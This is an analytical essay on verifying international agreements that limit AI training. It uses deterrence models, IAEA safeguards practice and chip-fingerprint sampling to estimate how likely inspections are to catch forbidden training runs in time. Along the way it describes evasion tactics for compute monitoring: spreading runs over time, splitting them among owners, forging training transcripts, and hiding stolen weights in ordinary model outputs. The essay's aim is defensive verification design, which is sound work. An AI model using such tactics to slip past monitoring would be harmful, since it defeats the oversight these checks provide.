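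Leaders can be right about detection and still misjudge the response. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the United States to limit missile defences. When the treaty was signed, such a radar had seemed very unlikely because it was almost certain to be detected. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that Soviet leaders built it anyway because they assumed that the American response would be acceptable. The United States demanded for more than six years that they dismantle it, and eventually prevailed. The Soviet leaders had misjudged L, the loss they would suffer if caught, rather than the probability of detection.

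Koch and colleagues studied three other violated agreements and concluded that violators usually cared more about the outcome than enforcers did. They acknowledge that studying only violations skews the sample, because it leaves out states that a verification system deterred.

False accusations weaken deterrence by making compliance costly. If a complying state faces a false accusation with probability α, and each one costs it F, Avenhaus shows that the required probability rises to

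q ≥ (G + αF)/(G + L)

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the ten weekly checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a complying state has a 40 percent chance of at least one. If a false accusation does as much damage as a true one (F = L), the ten checks deter gains up to 612 times the loss, instead of 1,023 times. The bigger problem may be that a complying state now expects to lose 0.4L and may decide to leave the agreement.

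### States that value the agreement itself

The second row assumes that the state gains nothing from the agreement except the chance to avoid a penalty. Suppose the agreement also benefits the state by 0.4 a year, because the other side's restraint makes it safer, and has ten years left to run. Being caught would end the agreement, so the state would lose 4 in addition to the penalty of 1. L rises from 1 to 5, the required detection probability falls from 91 to 67 percent, and two checks are enough. The effect shrinks as any fixed-term treaty nears its expiry, because the state has fewer years of benefit left to lose.

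A decisive success might also end the agreement, since the other side would have little reason to continue. The state would then lose the same 4 even if it succeeded, which cuts its gain to 6 and the required detection probability to 55 percent. Gan's model has a similar feature. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and that lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third, the agreement's value to each country rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and the detection probability needed to deter a breakout falls from 32 to 27 percent.

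*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that if each state prefers mutual restraint to having artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), a treaty would probably need little enforcement. The gain G would be negative, and the condition would hold even at q = 0. Each state would still want to know that the others were not building such a system, but verification would mainly reassure states that already wanted to comply. The argument depends on leaders believing that the system would endanger them as well as their rivals.

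Koch and colleagues found that governments are more likely to violate agreements that others forced them to accept. Such a government may welcome the agreement's collapse, in which case L could be smaller than the penalty alone.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building compliance mechanisms into AI chips, considers the objection that states would be too tempted to defect from an AI agreement. It calculates that a perceived 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides from defecting. This assumes that each side values winning the race only moderately more than the existing balance of power, and that defecting first gives it at most a 75 percent chance of winning.

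A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0. With a 75 percent chance of victory, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 if there is no risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11 percent removes the advantage over complying, provided that the agreement would have prevented the catastrophe. If victory is worth 10 instead, defecting is worth 7.5, and the risk has to reach about 87 percent. So a shared fear of catastrophe can replace a good deal of detection when the prize is modest, but a state that considers the prize decisive would have to think catastrophe very likely before it preferred to comply.

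## How many checks reach a single training run

A state that cheats only once may still face many checks. The detection probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k applies to a single act too, with k as the number of checks that could reveal it. A false signature may be subject to one check or none, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and inspecting any of them may turn up evidence of it. To find k, the verifier has to work out how much of the violation its checks can reach.

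### Finding bad items in a stock

Suppose that a stock contains N items, that d of them violate the agreement, and that an inspector examines n items at random and recognises every bad one in the sample. Any particular bad item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The violator goes undetected only if all d of them escape, which happens with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the verifier will accept a miss probability of β, it needs a sample of about

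n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The formula is exact for d = 1. For larger d it slightly overstates the required sample size, because an inspector doesn't examine the same item twice, so each good item found raises the odds that the next one is bad.

| Bad items among 100 | Items to examine for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 4 | 43 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 4 |

The first three rows come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's sampling tables, and the last two follow from the exact probabilities. The laboratory's training module is easy to misread because its formula defines d as the number of bad items the inspector will tolerate, so the slide for a "goal quantity" of one item gives a sample of 68. An inspector who used that sample to look for one missing item would have a 68 percent chance of finding it, and would need the slide for zero defects to reach 90 percent.

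If one item in a stock of 1,000 is bad, an inspector needs to check 900 items to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. If a tenth of the stock is bad, the same chance of finding at least one bad item takes about 20 inspections in a stock of 100 and 22 in a stock of a million. The number of inspections needed depends almost entirely on the share of the stock that is in violation.

One can also calculate the chance of a miss from the inspector's draws instead of the bad items, which gives (1 − d/N)^n. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for letting customers audit the work of AI companies whose models are secret, gives the example of a company that tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation while the customer verifies 1 percent of the total. Counting bad blocks gives a 63 percent chance of detection, and counting draws gives 65 percent, the figure in the paper. If the company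 tampered with only one block, the same sample would find it 1 percent of the time.

### Shavit's formula

With AI chips there are two complications. A chip that took part in a forbidden run may carry no evidence of it, and inspectors may come back several times while the run is going on. Shavit's formula for sampling chips and reading their fingerprints allows for both. Each round of inspections needs s samples, where

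s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × (T_m / T)

x = [H / (aTC)] × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

The terms are as follows:

- H is the size of the run in FLOPs, and a is the number of FLOPs that one chip performs in a day. H/a is therefore the number of chip-days the run needs.
- T is the length of the run in days, so H/(aT) is the number of chips it occupies.
- C is the number of chips the state owns. Dividing by it gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part.
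- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip records per day, and T_m is the number of days between rounds of inspection. Because the moments are random, a chip has a chance of e^(−f·T_m) of recording nothing in that time.
- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants.
- T_m/T appears because a run of T days meets T/T_m rounds, which can share the samples between them.

So x is ε, the probability of detection from one sampled chip, and the fraction with the logarithms is the value of k that raises the chance of detection to p.

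Shavit projects that training a model with a trillion parameters would take 1.27 × 10^26 FLOPs. At Shavit's figure of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs a day for an Nvidia H100 chip, the run needs 1.47 million chip-days. If a state owns 100,000 H100s, finishing in 30 days takes 49,000 of them, or 49 percent of its stock. If each chip in the run stores an average of 0.1 fingerprints a day, 95 percent of those chips will hold at least one after 30 days. A chip sampled at random from the state's whole stock therefore has about a 47 percent chance of holding a fingerprint from the run, and the chance that at least one of four sampled chips does is 92 percent.

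Shavit's table lists 60 samples a year for this case, at a detection probability of 90 percent. The formula gives 3.7 samples a month, or about 45 a year (49 if inspectors round up to four whole chips each month). Shavit appears to have replaced ln(1 − x) with −x, which is accurate only when x is small. The same substitution reproduces his other figures.

| Size of run (FLOPs) | Chips needed for 30 days | Samples a year, Shavit's table | Samples a year, recomputed |
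|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 121 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 988 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 (projected) | 3,819 | 771 | 758 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 (projected) | 49,000 | 60 | 45 |

The error is harmless because it makes the verifier sample more chips than it needs to. A verifier has to examine about one chip in 2,000 each year to catch the largest of these runs, but nearly one in four to catch a run the size of GPT-3.

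The formula shows how a weekly check in the running example could have a 50 percent chance of detection. If the 70-day run has the same size and the state has the same stock, the run occupies 21,000 chips. Once all of these hold a fingerprint, a weekly check of three randomly chosen chips has a 51 percent chance of exposing the run. In the first week, only half of them hold one, so the chance is 29 percent. The probability that the run goes undetected for all ten weeks is about 1 in 550, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ten checks at a steady 50 percent.

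A limit on the size of training runs can make early checks useless, because a run's fingerprints match those of a legal run until it passes the limit. So Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and H in his formula stands for the part of the run beyond the limit. If the 70-day run reaches exactly twice the limit, the first five weekly checks cannot reveal a violation, which leaves k = 5. At 50 percent detection per check, the chance of escape is then 1 in 32, and the largest deterrable gain is 31 times the loss instead of 1,023. All ten checks count only if the run is illegal from the first day, for example because the agreement requires a licence before it starts.

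A run that exceeds the limit by a tenth is even harder to catch. On 49,000 chips, the illegal part lasts three days, and four samples afterwards have only a 42 percent chance of finding a fingerprint from it. Shavit thinks this may not matter much, since models improve slowly with extra computation. He also suggests halving H, which would set the limit at half the size the parties really want to prevent.

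### Slower runs, faster runs and shared runs

A state might try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer. If it uses half as many chips for twice as long, each sampled chip is half as likely to have taken part. But the run spans twice as many rounds of inspection, so inspectors draw the same number of incriminating chips on average.

The state still gains a little by spreading the run over more time, because the inspectors become more likely to draw no incriminating chips even though the average number they draw stays the same. Assume, as Shavit does for this calculation, that every chip in the run holds a fingerprint. If the run fills 49 percent of the stock and the verifier aims for 90 percent detection, the inspectors draw 1.7 incriminating chips on average and have a 10 percent chance of drawing none. If the state spreads the run very thinly over a very long time, the average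 is still 1.7, but the chance of drawing none rises to 19 percent.

Shavit reports that stretching a run to up to 100 times its original length lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 percent. His plot covers runs that would occupy at most 20 percent of the stock at their original length. The 49 percent case is outside that range, and its probability of detection falls further, from 90 percent to 85 percent if the run takes twice as long and towards 81 percent if it takes far longer. A verifier can make up the difference with a few more samples, and the state has to wait longer for its model.

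Using more chips to finish sooner makes the state more likely to be caught. The run produces about 147,000 fingerprints either way, because it needs a fixed number of chip-days. On 49,000 chips, that is three per chip, two of them redundant. If the state uses all 100,000 chips and finishes in 15 days, 77 percent of them hold at least one fingerprint, and four samples after the run have a 99.7 percent chance of finding one.

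Splitting the run among several owners is a more promising way to evade detection. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 chips, contribute 4,900 each to the run. A verifier that takes four samples from one company has a 17 percent chance of detecting it, compared with 85 percent if it takes four from every company. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, so that the verifier samples from the whole world's stock of chips. This needs many more samples, and he expects it to be practical only for the largest runs.

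Stretching out a run helps a state much more against a verifier that relies on accounting for chip-time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips do, let the verifier confirm the entries, and show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. In a state with 100,000 chips, the run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOPs takes up 49 percent of all chip-time if it lasts a month but only 4 percent if it lasts a year. To rule out the year-long run, the verifier would have to account for more than 96 percent of chip-time. The paper calls this a non-trivial argument for most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

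### Large stocks and small violations

American defence analysts faced the same problem with the MX, an intercontinental missile that the United States planned to hide among a much larger number of shelters. *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980) examined how an inspector could confirm that there were no extra missiles without learning where the permitted ones were. Its model had 4,000 shelters and 200 permitted missiles. In one scheme, a neutral party writes the shelter numbers on 4,000 balls and covers them, and the owner withdraws the 200 balls for its occupied shelters. The inspector then draws from the other 3,800, whose shelters should all be empty.

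Berinati and Henry's scheme was more likely to detect the violations they considered more dangerous. By their formula, opening 100 shelters gives a 99.6 percent chance of detection if the owner has hidden 200 illegal missiles, but only 41 percent if it has hidden 20. Opening 20 shelters lowers those chances to 66 and 10 percent. They thought that an owner with 200 extra missiles might well be ready to start a war, and that inspectors might be able to tolerate 20 if inspections were frequent enough.

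They also compared a scheme in which the inspector opens one shelter in each of several groups of 20, and searches further only where a missile turns up. It did worse against small violations, partly because an owner who knows the plan can choose how to distribute the illegal missiles among the groups. Chip inspections could have a similar problem. Examining many chips at each data centre lowers the cost per chip, but if the forbidden run is in a different building, checking sixty chips is no more likely to find it than checking one.

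Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a much larger stock. He assumed 2.5 billion chips worldwide, deliberately far more than existed, and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, by a calculation he describes as extremely rough. His formula is nearly the same as Shavit's. It omits the term for chips that hold no fingerprint, but this makes almost no difference over a year. For comparison, Baker counts about 25,000 seals and estimates 140,000 other items that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines annually.

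Shavit similarly estimated the staff needed. To detect a run of about 10^25 FLOPs anywhere among ten million chips, inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the Agency had in 2021.

These burdens will grow as chips improve. If each chip in the worked case were three times as fast, the run would need only 16,300 of them, and the monthly sample would rise from four chips to fourteen. Doubling the stock of chips also doubles the sample when the violation uses only a small share of them.

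The gain a verifier can deter grows much faster than the number of samples, because tripling the samples raises the chance of detection from 90 to 99.9 percent. Tripling would raise Baker's range to 170,000 to 1.7 million chips a year. In the worked case, four chips a month deter a gain of about eleven times the loss, while twelve deter a gain of more than 1,800 times the loss. This strongly favors the verifier if the samples are independent and the forbidden chips are in the stock it samples from.

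### Violations that meet only one check

Suppose a state files 1,000 declarations a year, one for each large computing job, and one of them misstates the data used. A verifier that audits 100 declarations at random has a 10 percent chance of picking that one. The other declarations are true, so k is at most one, and the thousands of chips the state owns do not improve the verifier's chance of detecting the violation.

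Small training runs come close to this. A state might fine-tune a permitted model, training it briefly on forbidden material. If this takes 1,000 chips for three days, four samples from a stock of 100,000 chips have about a 1 percent chance of finding a fingerprint. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning can do substantial harm and that his design doesn't cover it.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to test whether scientists actually carried out a training run they reported. The verifier draws segments of the run at random, repeats the computation, and compares the results. If the scientists invented 10 percent of the segments, 29 draws will expose the forgery at least 95 percent of the time. In one test of the method, ten draws missed all the invented segments in 47 percent of runs, compared with a calculated 30 percent. The number of runs was small, so some of the gap may be chance.

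A forger who fabricates less is much harder to catch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns about records that join stretches of different training runs and present them as one. Because each stretch is genuine, repeating the computation reveals nothing except at the join. If the record has 1,000 segments and one join, checking 29 segments at random has a 2.9 percent chance of finding it, and a 90 percent chance requires checking 900. The report instead recommends running tests that need little compute on every segment. Even if such a test recognised only one join in five, it would have a 20 percent chance of catching the forgery, compared with 2.9 percent for 29 perfect repetitions.

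In Shavit's design, a forged record could cancel the benefit of sampling many chips, because all the fingerprints from one run lead to the same transcript. If the state forges a transcript that makes the run look legal, the inspectors may examine sixty chips and still depend on one test of that transcript. If the test recognises forgeries half the time, the probability of detection is 50 percent.

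### When one piece of evidence is not enough

In Shavit's scheme, one incriminating chip is enough because a fingerprint from a forbidden run is close to proof. Weaker evidence requires more samples. If the verifier in the worked case wanted two incriminating chips before accusing anyone, four samples would succeed only 63 percent of the time, and it would need seven to get back above 90 percent.

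*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with thieves who smuggle a model out of a data centre by hiding pieces of it in the model's ordinary messages. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden pieces, a verifier has to sample 460 messages to be 99 percent sure of getting at least one that does. If it needs 100 such messages to recognise a theft, it has to sample 12,460.

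Continuous monitoring can supply that many samples. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies how to recognise training from a site's electricity use in 300-second windows. A 70-day run fills 20,160 such windows, so a single decision to cheat is exposed to 20,160 checks. But the study sets its detector to flag 1 percent of windows without training. A site that never trains anything would therefore produce about 200 false signals in 70 days, so one signal is not proof of training.

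The solution is to combine the windows into one running test, which the study designs so that an innocent site's chance of ever triggering an alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the verifier watches. Varying the chips' work was the only way of hiding that succeeded in a large fraction of windows. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator does this so well that only 2 percent of windows give a signal. That is about 400 signals over 70 days, compared with about 200 at an innocent site. If the windows were independent, an innocent site's count would rarely differ from its average by more than about 30, so the extra signals would be obvious. Successive windows in one building are probably not independent, so the verifier would need to watch for longer, or might never be sure.

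### Evidence that outlasts the run

In Shavit's design, inspections can still expose a state that has returned to compliance, because the fingerprints stay on the chips after the run ends. Each later sample of chips from the stock is as likely to contain a fingerprint from the run as a sample taken on the run's last day.

This lets k keep growing. In the worked case, the state has an 8 percent chance of escaping the first month's four samples. That chance falls to 0.7 percent after a second month and 0.05 percent after a third, if the inspectors draw a new random sample each time. To erase the evidence, the state would have to tamper with all 49,000 chips, and one chip with signs of tampering would be as damaging as one with a fingerprint. It might also scrap the chips. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction of old chips to make sure nobody diverts them, and they could read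 the fingerprints at the same time. Shavit's alternative is for each chip to send its fingerprints to a server that the verifier trusts, where they would remain after the chip is destroyed.

The records needed to interpret fingerprints are much longer than the fingerprints themselves. To repeat parts of a computation, the verifier needs the data that went into it, which may include medical records or classified material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the data costs only about 0.01 percent as much as processing it, so the obstacle is confidentiality. It suggests keeping the data for only a short time, perhaps days. This would do little to hide a 70-day run from weekly checks. But if the data were deleted after three days, a weekly check would catch an act that took a few hours only if it happened in the last three days, a 3 in 7 chance before any other source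 of error. The paper also suggests that the verifier choose a random sample of the data without seeing it, and that the owner store only that sample.

Stored evidence also lets the verifier use methods that didn't exist when the violation took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes storing programs securely until better analysis methods are available, which might deter a state that knows today's methods are unreliable. Suppose today's test has a 10 percent chance of recognising a disguised program, and a test five years from now has a 90 percent chance. If the tests are independent, the state's chance of escaping both is 9 percent. Repeating today's test on the same file would add almost nothing. The state has to guess how good the later test will be, and a cautious government may guess high. Whether a discovery after five years would deter it depends on what other states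 could still do about the violation by then.

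## Whether detection comes before the violation pays off

A discovery deters a violation only if other states can still do something about it. Timely detection means detection early enough for them to respond before the violation pays off. Let D be the number of days from the start of the violation until it pays off, and R the number of days other states need to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. Only checks in the first D − R days are timely. If the verifier checks every m days, and the first check comes m days after the violation begins, the number of timely checks is

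k = (D − R)/m, rounded down

The effective detection probability is still q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k, but k now counts only the checks made before the violation pays off. Later checks add little because a violator who has already won can escape much of the penalty.

Suppose that other states need 28 days to respond to the 70-day training run. The weekly checks on days 7 to 42 are then timely, and the four from day 49 onwards are not. With six timely checks that each have a 50 percent chance of detection, the state has a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all of them, so q falls from 99.9 to 98.4 percent. This small drop in q cuts the largest gain the verifier can deter from 1,023 times the loss to 63 times.

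| Length of run (days) | Timely weekly checks | q | Largest G/L deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 16 | 99.998% | 65,535 |
| 70 | 6 | 98.4% | 63 |
| 49 | 3 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 35 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The state can therefore gain a great deal by hurrying, even though hurrying would make it easier to catch if the verifier had no deadline. The run that occupies 21,000 of a state's 100,000 chips for 70 days would take 30 days on 49,000 chips, and four weekly checks of three random chips would expose it 99.7 percent of the time. But the earliest check comes on day 7, when the run has 23 days left and other states need 28 to respond, so even a detection that day would be too late.

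Early checks also tend to be weaker because many chips hold no fingerprint yet. If the verifier samples three chips a week, the six timely checks miss the 70-day run about 1 time in 33, instead of 1 in 64.

A verifier can check more often. Daily checks, each with a 50 percent chance of detection, would give it two timely attempts to detect the 30-day run, or a 75 percent chance overall. Other states can also make more checks timely by responding faster. If they agree in advance what they will do and cut their response time R to 14 days, two weekly checks become timely for the 30-day run. For the 70-day run, the number of timely checks rises from six to eight, which raises the largest deterrable gain from 63 to 255 times the loss with the same inspection schedule.

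### How nuclear safeguards set the deadline

Nuclear inspectors have worked with deadlines of this kind for decades. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made from it. It defines conversion time as the time a state needs to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

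| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device, which is the only margin for a response. If inspectors discover on day 10 that plutonium metal is missing, the state may already have made it into weapon parts. The IAEA's conversion time corresponds to D, and its definition does not subtract R.

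The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. Inspectors look for protracted diversion mainly by drawing up a balance of all the material at a site. To detect abrupt diversion, they also need to visit between balances, because the state may finish a weapon before the next balance.

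The IAEA's standard sampling levels are 20, 50 and 90 percent. By the condition G/L ≤ q/(1 − q), these would deter gains of up to 0.25, 1 and 9 times the loss. The IAEA warns that an inspection's actual detection probability can be lower than its sampling level, because an inspector has to pick the falsified item and then recognise it. If a sample has a 90 percent chance of including the one falsified item and the instrument recognises it 80 percent of the time, q is 72 percent. The IAEA does not calculate a deterrent effect, calling deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but it expects better detection to deter more.

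Timeliness rules have become less uniform. The IAEA used to set inspection frequency by type of facility and material. It now designs an approach for each state, with targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier IAEA definition that already allowed longer detection times in states where the Agency had concluded that no undeclared material existed. That seems reasonable, since a state without hidden plants would first have to build them.

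### Interim inspections

Full inventories are expensive, so inspectors make shorter visits between them. In *Interim Inspection*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) looked for the schedule of a limited number of such visits that minimises the expected time until detection, rather than one that maximises the probability of detection.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) worked this out for nuclear sites in the European Union in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*. In one of their models, a full inventory at the end of the year always reveals any violation, and the inspector may make one unannounced visit before then. The state chooses when to violate without knowing the date of the visit, and wants to stay undetected for as long as possible.

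If the visit always comes in the middle of the year, the state can start at the beginning of the year or just after the visit, and either way it has six months before the next check. The inspector does better by choosing the date at random. The best random rule reduces the expected delay before detection to 12/e months, where e is about 2.718, or 4.4 months. (Avenhaus and Krieger give 1.47 quarters, which they mistakenly convert to 3.4 months.) Under this rule the inspector never visits after the first 7.6 months, because a violation that starts later would run for less than 4.4 months before the inventory.

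If the visit has a probability ε of revealing the violation, the expected delay becomes 12 × e^(−ε) months, which is 7.3 months at ε = 0.5. With two visits, the expected delay is 2.6 months if they are perfect and 5.2 months if ε is 0.5.

Avenhaus and Krieger's example of a storage site shows how small ε may be. The store at the Emsland nuclear power plant in Germany has room for 125 casks of spent fuel. By their figures, one cask holds about 95 kg of plutonium, almost twelve significant quantities, so the inspector has to notice a single broken seal. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves two or three hours for checking seals. An inspector who checks 36 seals in a full store has a 29 percent chance of finding the broken one. One such visit a year would reduce the expected delay only from twelve months to nine. The site also has cameras, and inspectors can read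 newer electronic seals from outside the hall, so the real chance of detection is presumably higher.

The average delay can mislead when a state needs only a fixed amount of time. Avenhaus and Krieger note that two perfect visits bring the average below the three months they assume a state needs to convert spent fuel. But if the state needs exactly three undisturbed months, it can start at the beginning of the year, after three months or after six, and two visits can interrupt only two of these three periods. Whatever schedule the inspector uses, at least one starting date gives the state at least a one in three chance of finishing before a visit. So q is at most 67 percent, and the visits deter a violation only if the gain is no more than twice the loss.

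*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) deals with this version of the problem. It defines a critical time within which inspectors must detect the violation, and looks for conditions under which a fixed number of inspections deters a state that will violate at most once. This is closer to the case of a forbidden training run. If weekly checks each have a 50 percent chance of detecting the run, the average time to detection is about 14 days if the state keeps going, whether it needs 30 days or 70, so the average doesn't show whether the verifier can stop the run.

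### Catching a run before it ends

Shavit's scheme for sampling chips is meant to expose a forbidden training run within a set time after it ends, 30 days in his examples. If other states then need 28 days to respond, they may not finish until 58 days after the violator has its model. That is soon enough only if the violator needs about two months or more to benefit from the model.

Shavit suggests that verifiers who want to act sooner can set the limit at a fraction of the size they want to prevent and sample chips continuously. Suppose the 70-day run reaches the dangerous size on its last day. With a limit at half that size, the run becomes illegal on day 35, and the check on day 42 is the only timely one that can reveal the violation. With a limit at a tenth, the run is illegal from day 7, and five timely checks can reveal it, which gives a detection probability of 97 percent. With a limit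 at 60 percent or more, no timely check can reveal it.

Lower limits require more sampling to enforce. In the worked case of 100,000 chips, catching a 30-day run a tenth as large takes about 590 samples a year instead of 45. The rules would also cover a larger number of ordinary commercial runs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with very low limits, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. On 21,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed, the 70-day run would pass the 10^24 limit after about 13 hours, so all six timely checks would count.

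But a low limit gives inspectors more time only against runs that go far beyond it. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. The same 21,000 chips could do that in a little over two days, so a weekly check would probably come too late. The draft treaty therefore also forbids clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous access. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. D is therefore very long for a state that obeys the rule on clusters, and a state that wants to go faster has to break that rule first.

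### Whether one run is enough

The deadline matters most if a single training run can be decisive. One reason it might be is that seizing the chips afterwards doesn't take back a model if its owner has already copied the weights. Another, from Scher and colleagues, is that AI systems that can do AI research might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. If a state secretly reached that point while its rivals kept the agreement, those rivals might never catch up.

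Evidence from the present race suggests that leads don't last long. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, concludes that frontier AI capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But these figures describe competitors who are still developing AI. Under an agreement the others have stopped, so a violator's lead lasts at least as long as the others need to restart. The estimates are reassuring only if the complying states have kept the staff and chips to resume quickly.

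A stronger reason for doubt is that producing a frontier model takes more than one training run. Developers first test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, draw on documents from their January 2026 stock market listings.

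| Company | R&D computing | Final runs' share | Other work per 70-day run | Weekly checks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% | 659 days | 94 |
| Z.ai | $216 million (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 12.3% | 499 days | 71 |
| MiniMax | $141 million (late 2024 to late 2025) | 22.6% | 240 days | 34 |

The last two columns assume that a state divides its computing as the company did and does everything on the same chips, one task after another. A real developer runs experiments and training side by side and spreads its research over several models, so the figures in those columns are rough.

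Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending, not FLOPs. Chips sit idle more often during research, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the money. Spending may still be the better measure for counting inspections, because a state pays for the time it occupies a chip and inspectors can find the chip at any point in that time. The estimates have wide margins of error. Leaving out the final runs of MiniMax's video models lowers the company's share to 12.2 percent, which they treat as a lower bound.

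Forecasts for larger budgets show a similar pattern. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of a scenario about AI's near future, projected that the leading company would use about 35 percent of its computing for research experiments in 2027 and 20 percent to generate training data, with smaller shares for training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

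More chips also help a violator, because a state with more chips relative to the size of its planned training run can finish sooner, perhaps before any inspection could catch it in time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that developers' stocks of computing power have kept growing while the growth of training runs has slowed.

Using the model can also take a lot of computing. A single copy runs on modest hardware, but a state that wants thousands of copies for research or military planning needs many chips for months. Suppose the 30-day run benefits the state only after another 60 days of heavy use. D is then 90 days, and eight weekly checks are timely instead of none, provided they can still find evidence of the run or recognise the forbidden model in use. Other states could then stop the large-scale use, though the violator would keep its copies.

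### What a follower can skip

The long preparation protects the verifier less if the violator can shorten it by using other companies' work. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they learn from publications and rumours or train on the output of leading models. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation. Anthropic, an American AI company, has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for training. Z.ai's share does not fit, because it is close to OpenAI's even though Z.ai also trails the leaders. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

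Other evidence suggests that followers need less computing than leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training computing. A state that breaks an agreement could presumably gain a similar advantage from its own past work. It could run its experiments before the agreement takes effect, keep the results, and leave only the final run for later. When the IAEA sets conversion times, it likewise assumes that the state has already built its plants and tested its processes.

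The IAEA also maps acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. In one example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the separated material to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors can look for any of these steps. For planning, the IAEA estimates how long inspectors have to detect a given step, which may be the whole time from the diversion to the end of the path. An AI verifier could do the same with experiments, data generation and training, but only if the agreement bans the early steps or at least requires states to declare them.

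### Rules that reach research

If an agreement limits only the size of training runs, the earlier work adds nothing to k. Each experiment is small enough to be legal, so a verifier could inspect all 659 days of that work and find no violation.

Recent proposals change this by restricting research. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification, such as methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Their main reason is that better algorithms and data let a training run of a given size produce more capable models, so a fixed size limit gradually prevents less. The restrictions would also make timely detection more likely, though Scher and colleagues do not calculate by how much. Suppose a weekly check has only a 5 percent chance of recognising forbidden research. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, the work before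 a 30-day run would take about 280 days, which allows 40 checks, all of them timely. Together they would have an 87 percent chance of catching the state, compared with no timely detection under the size limit alone. If each check had a 1 percent chance, the total would fall to 33 percent.

Whether 5 percent is realistic depends on how much computing the research needs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of these innovations. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail at larger scale, so a state that wants to be sure an idea works has to test it on more chips. Scher expects these larger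 tests to be easier to detect.

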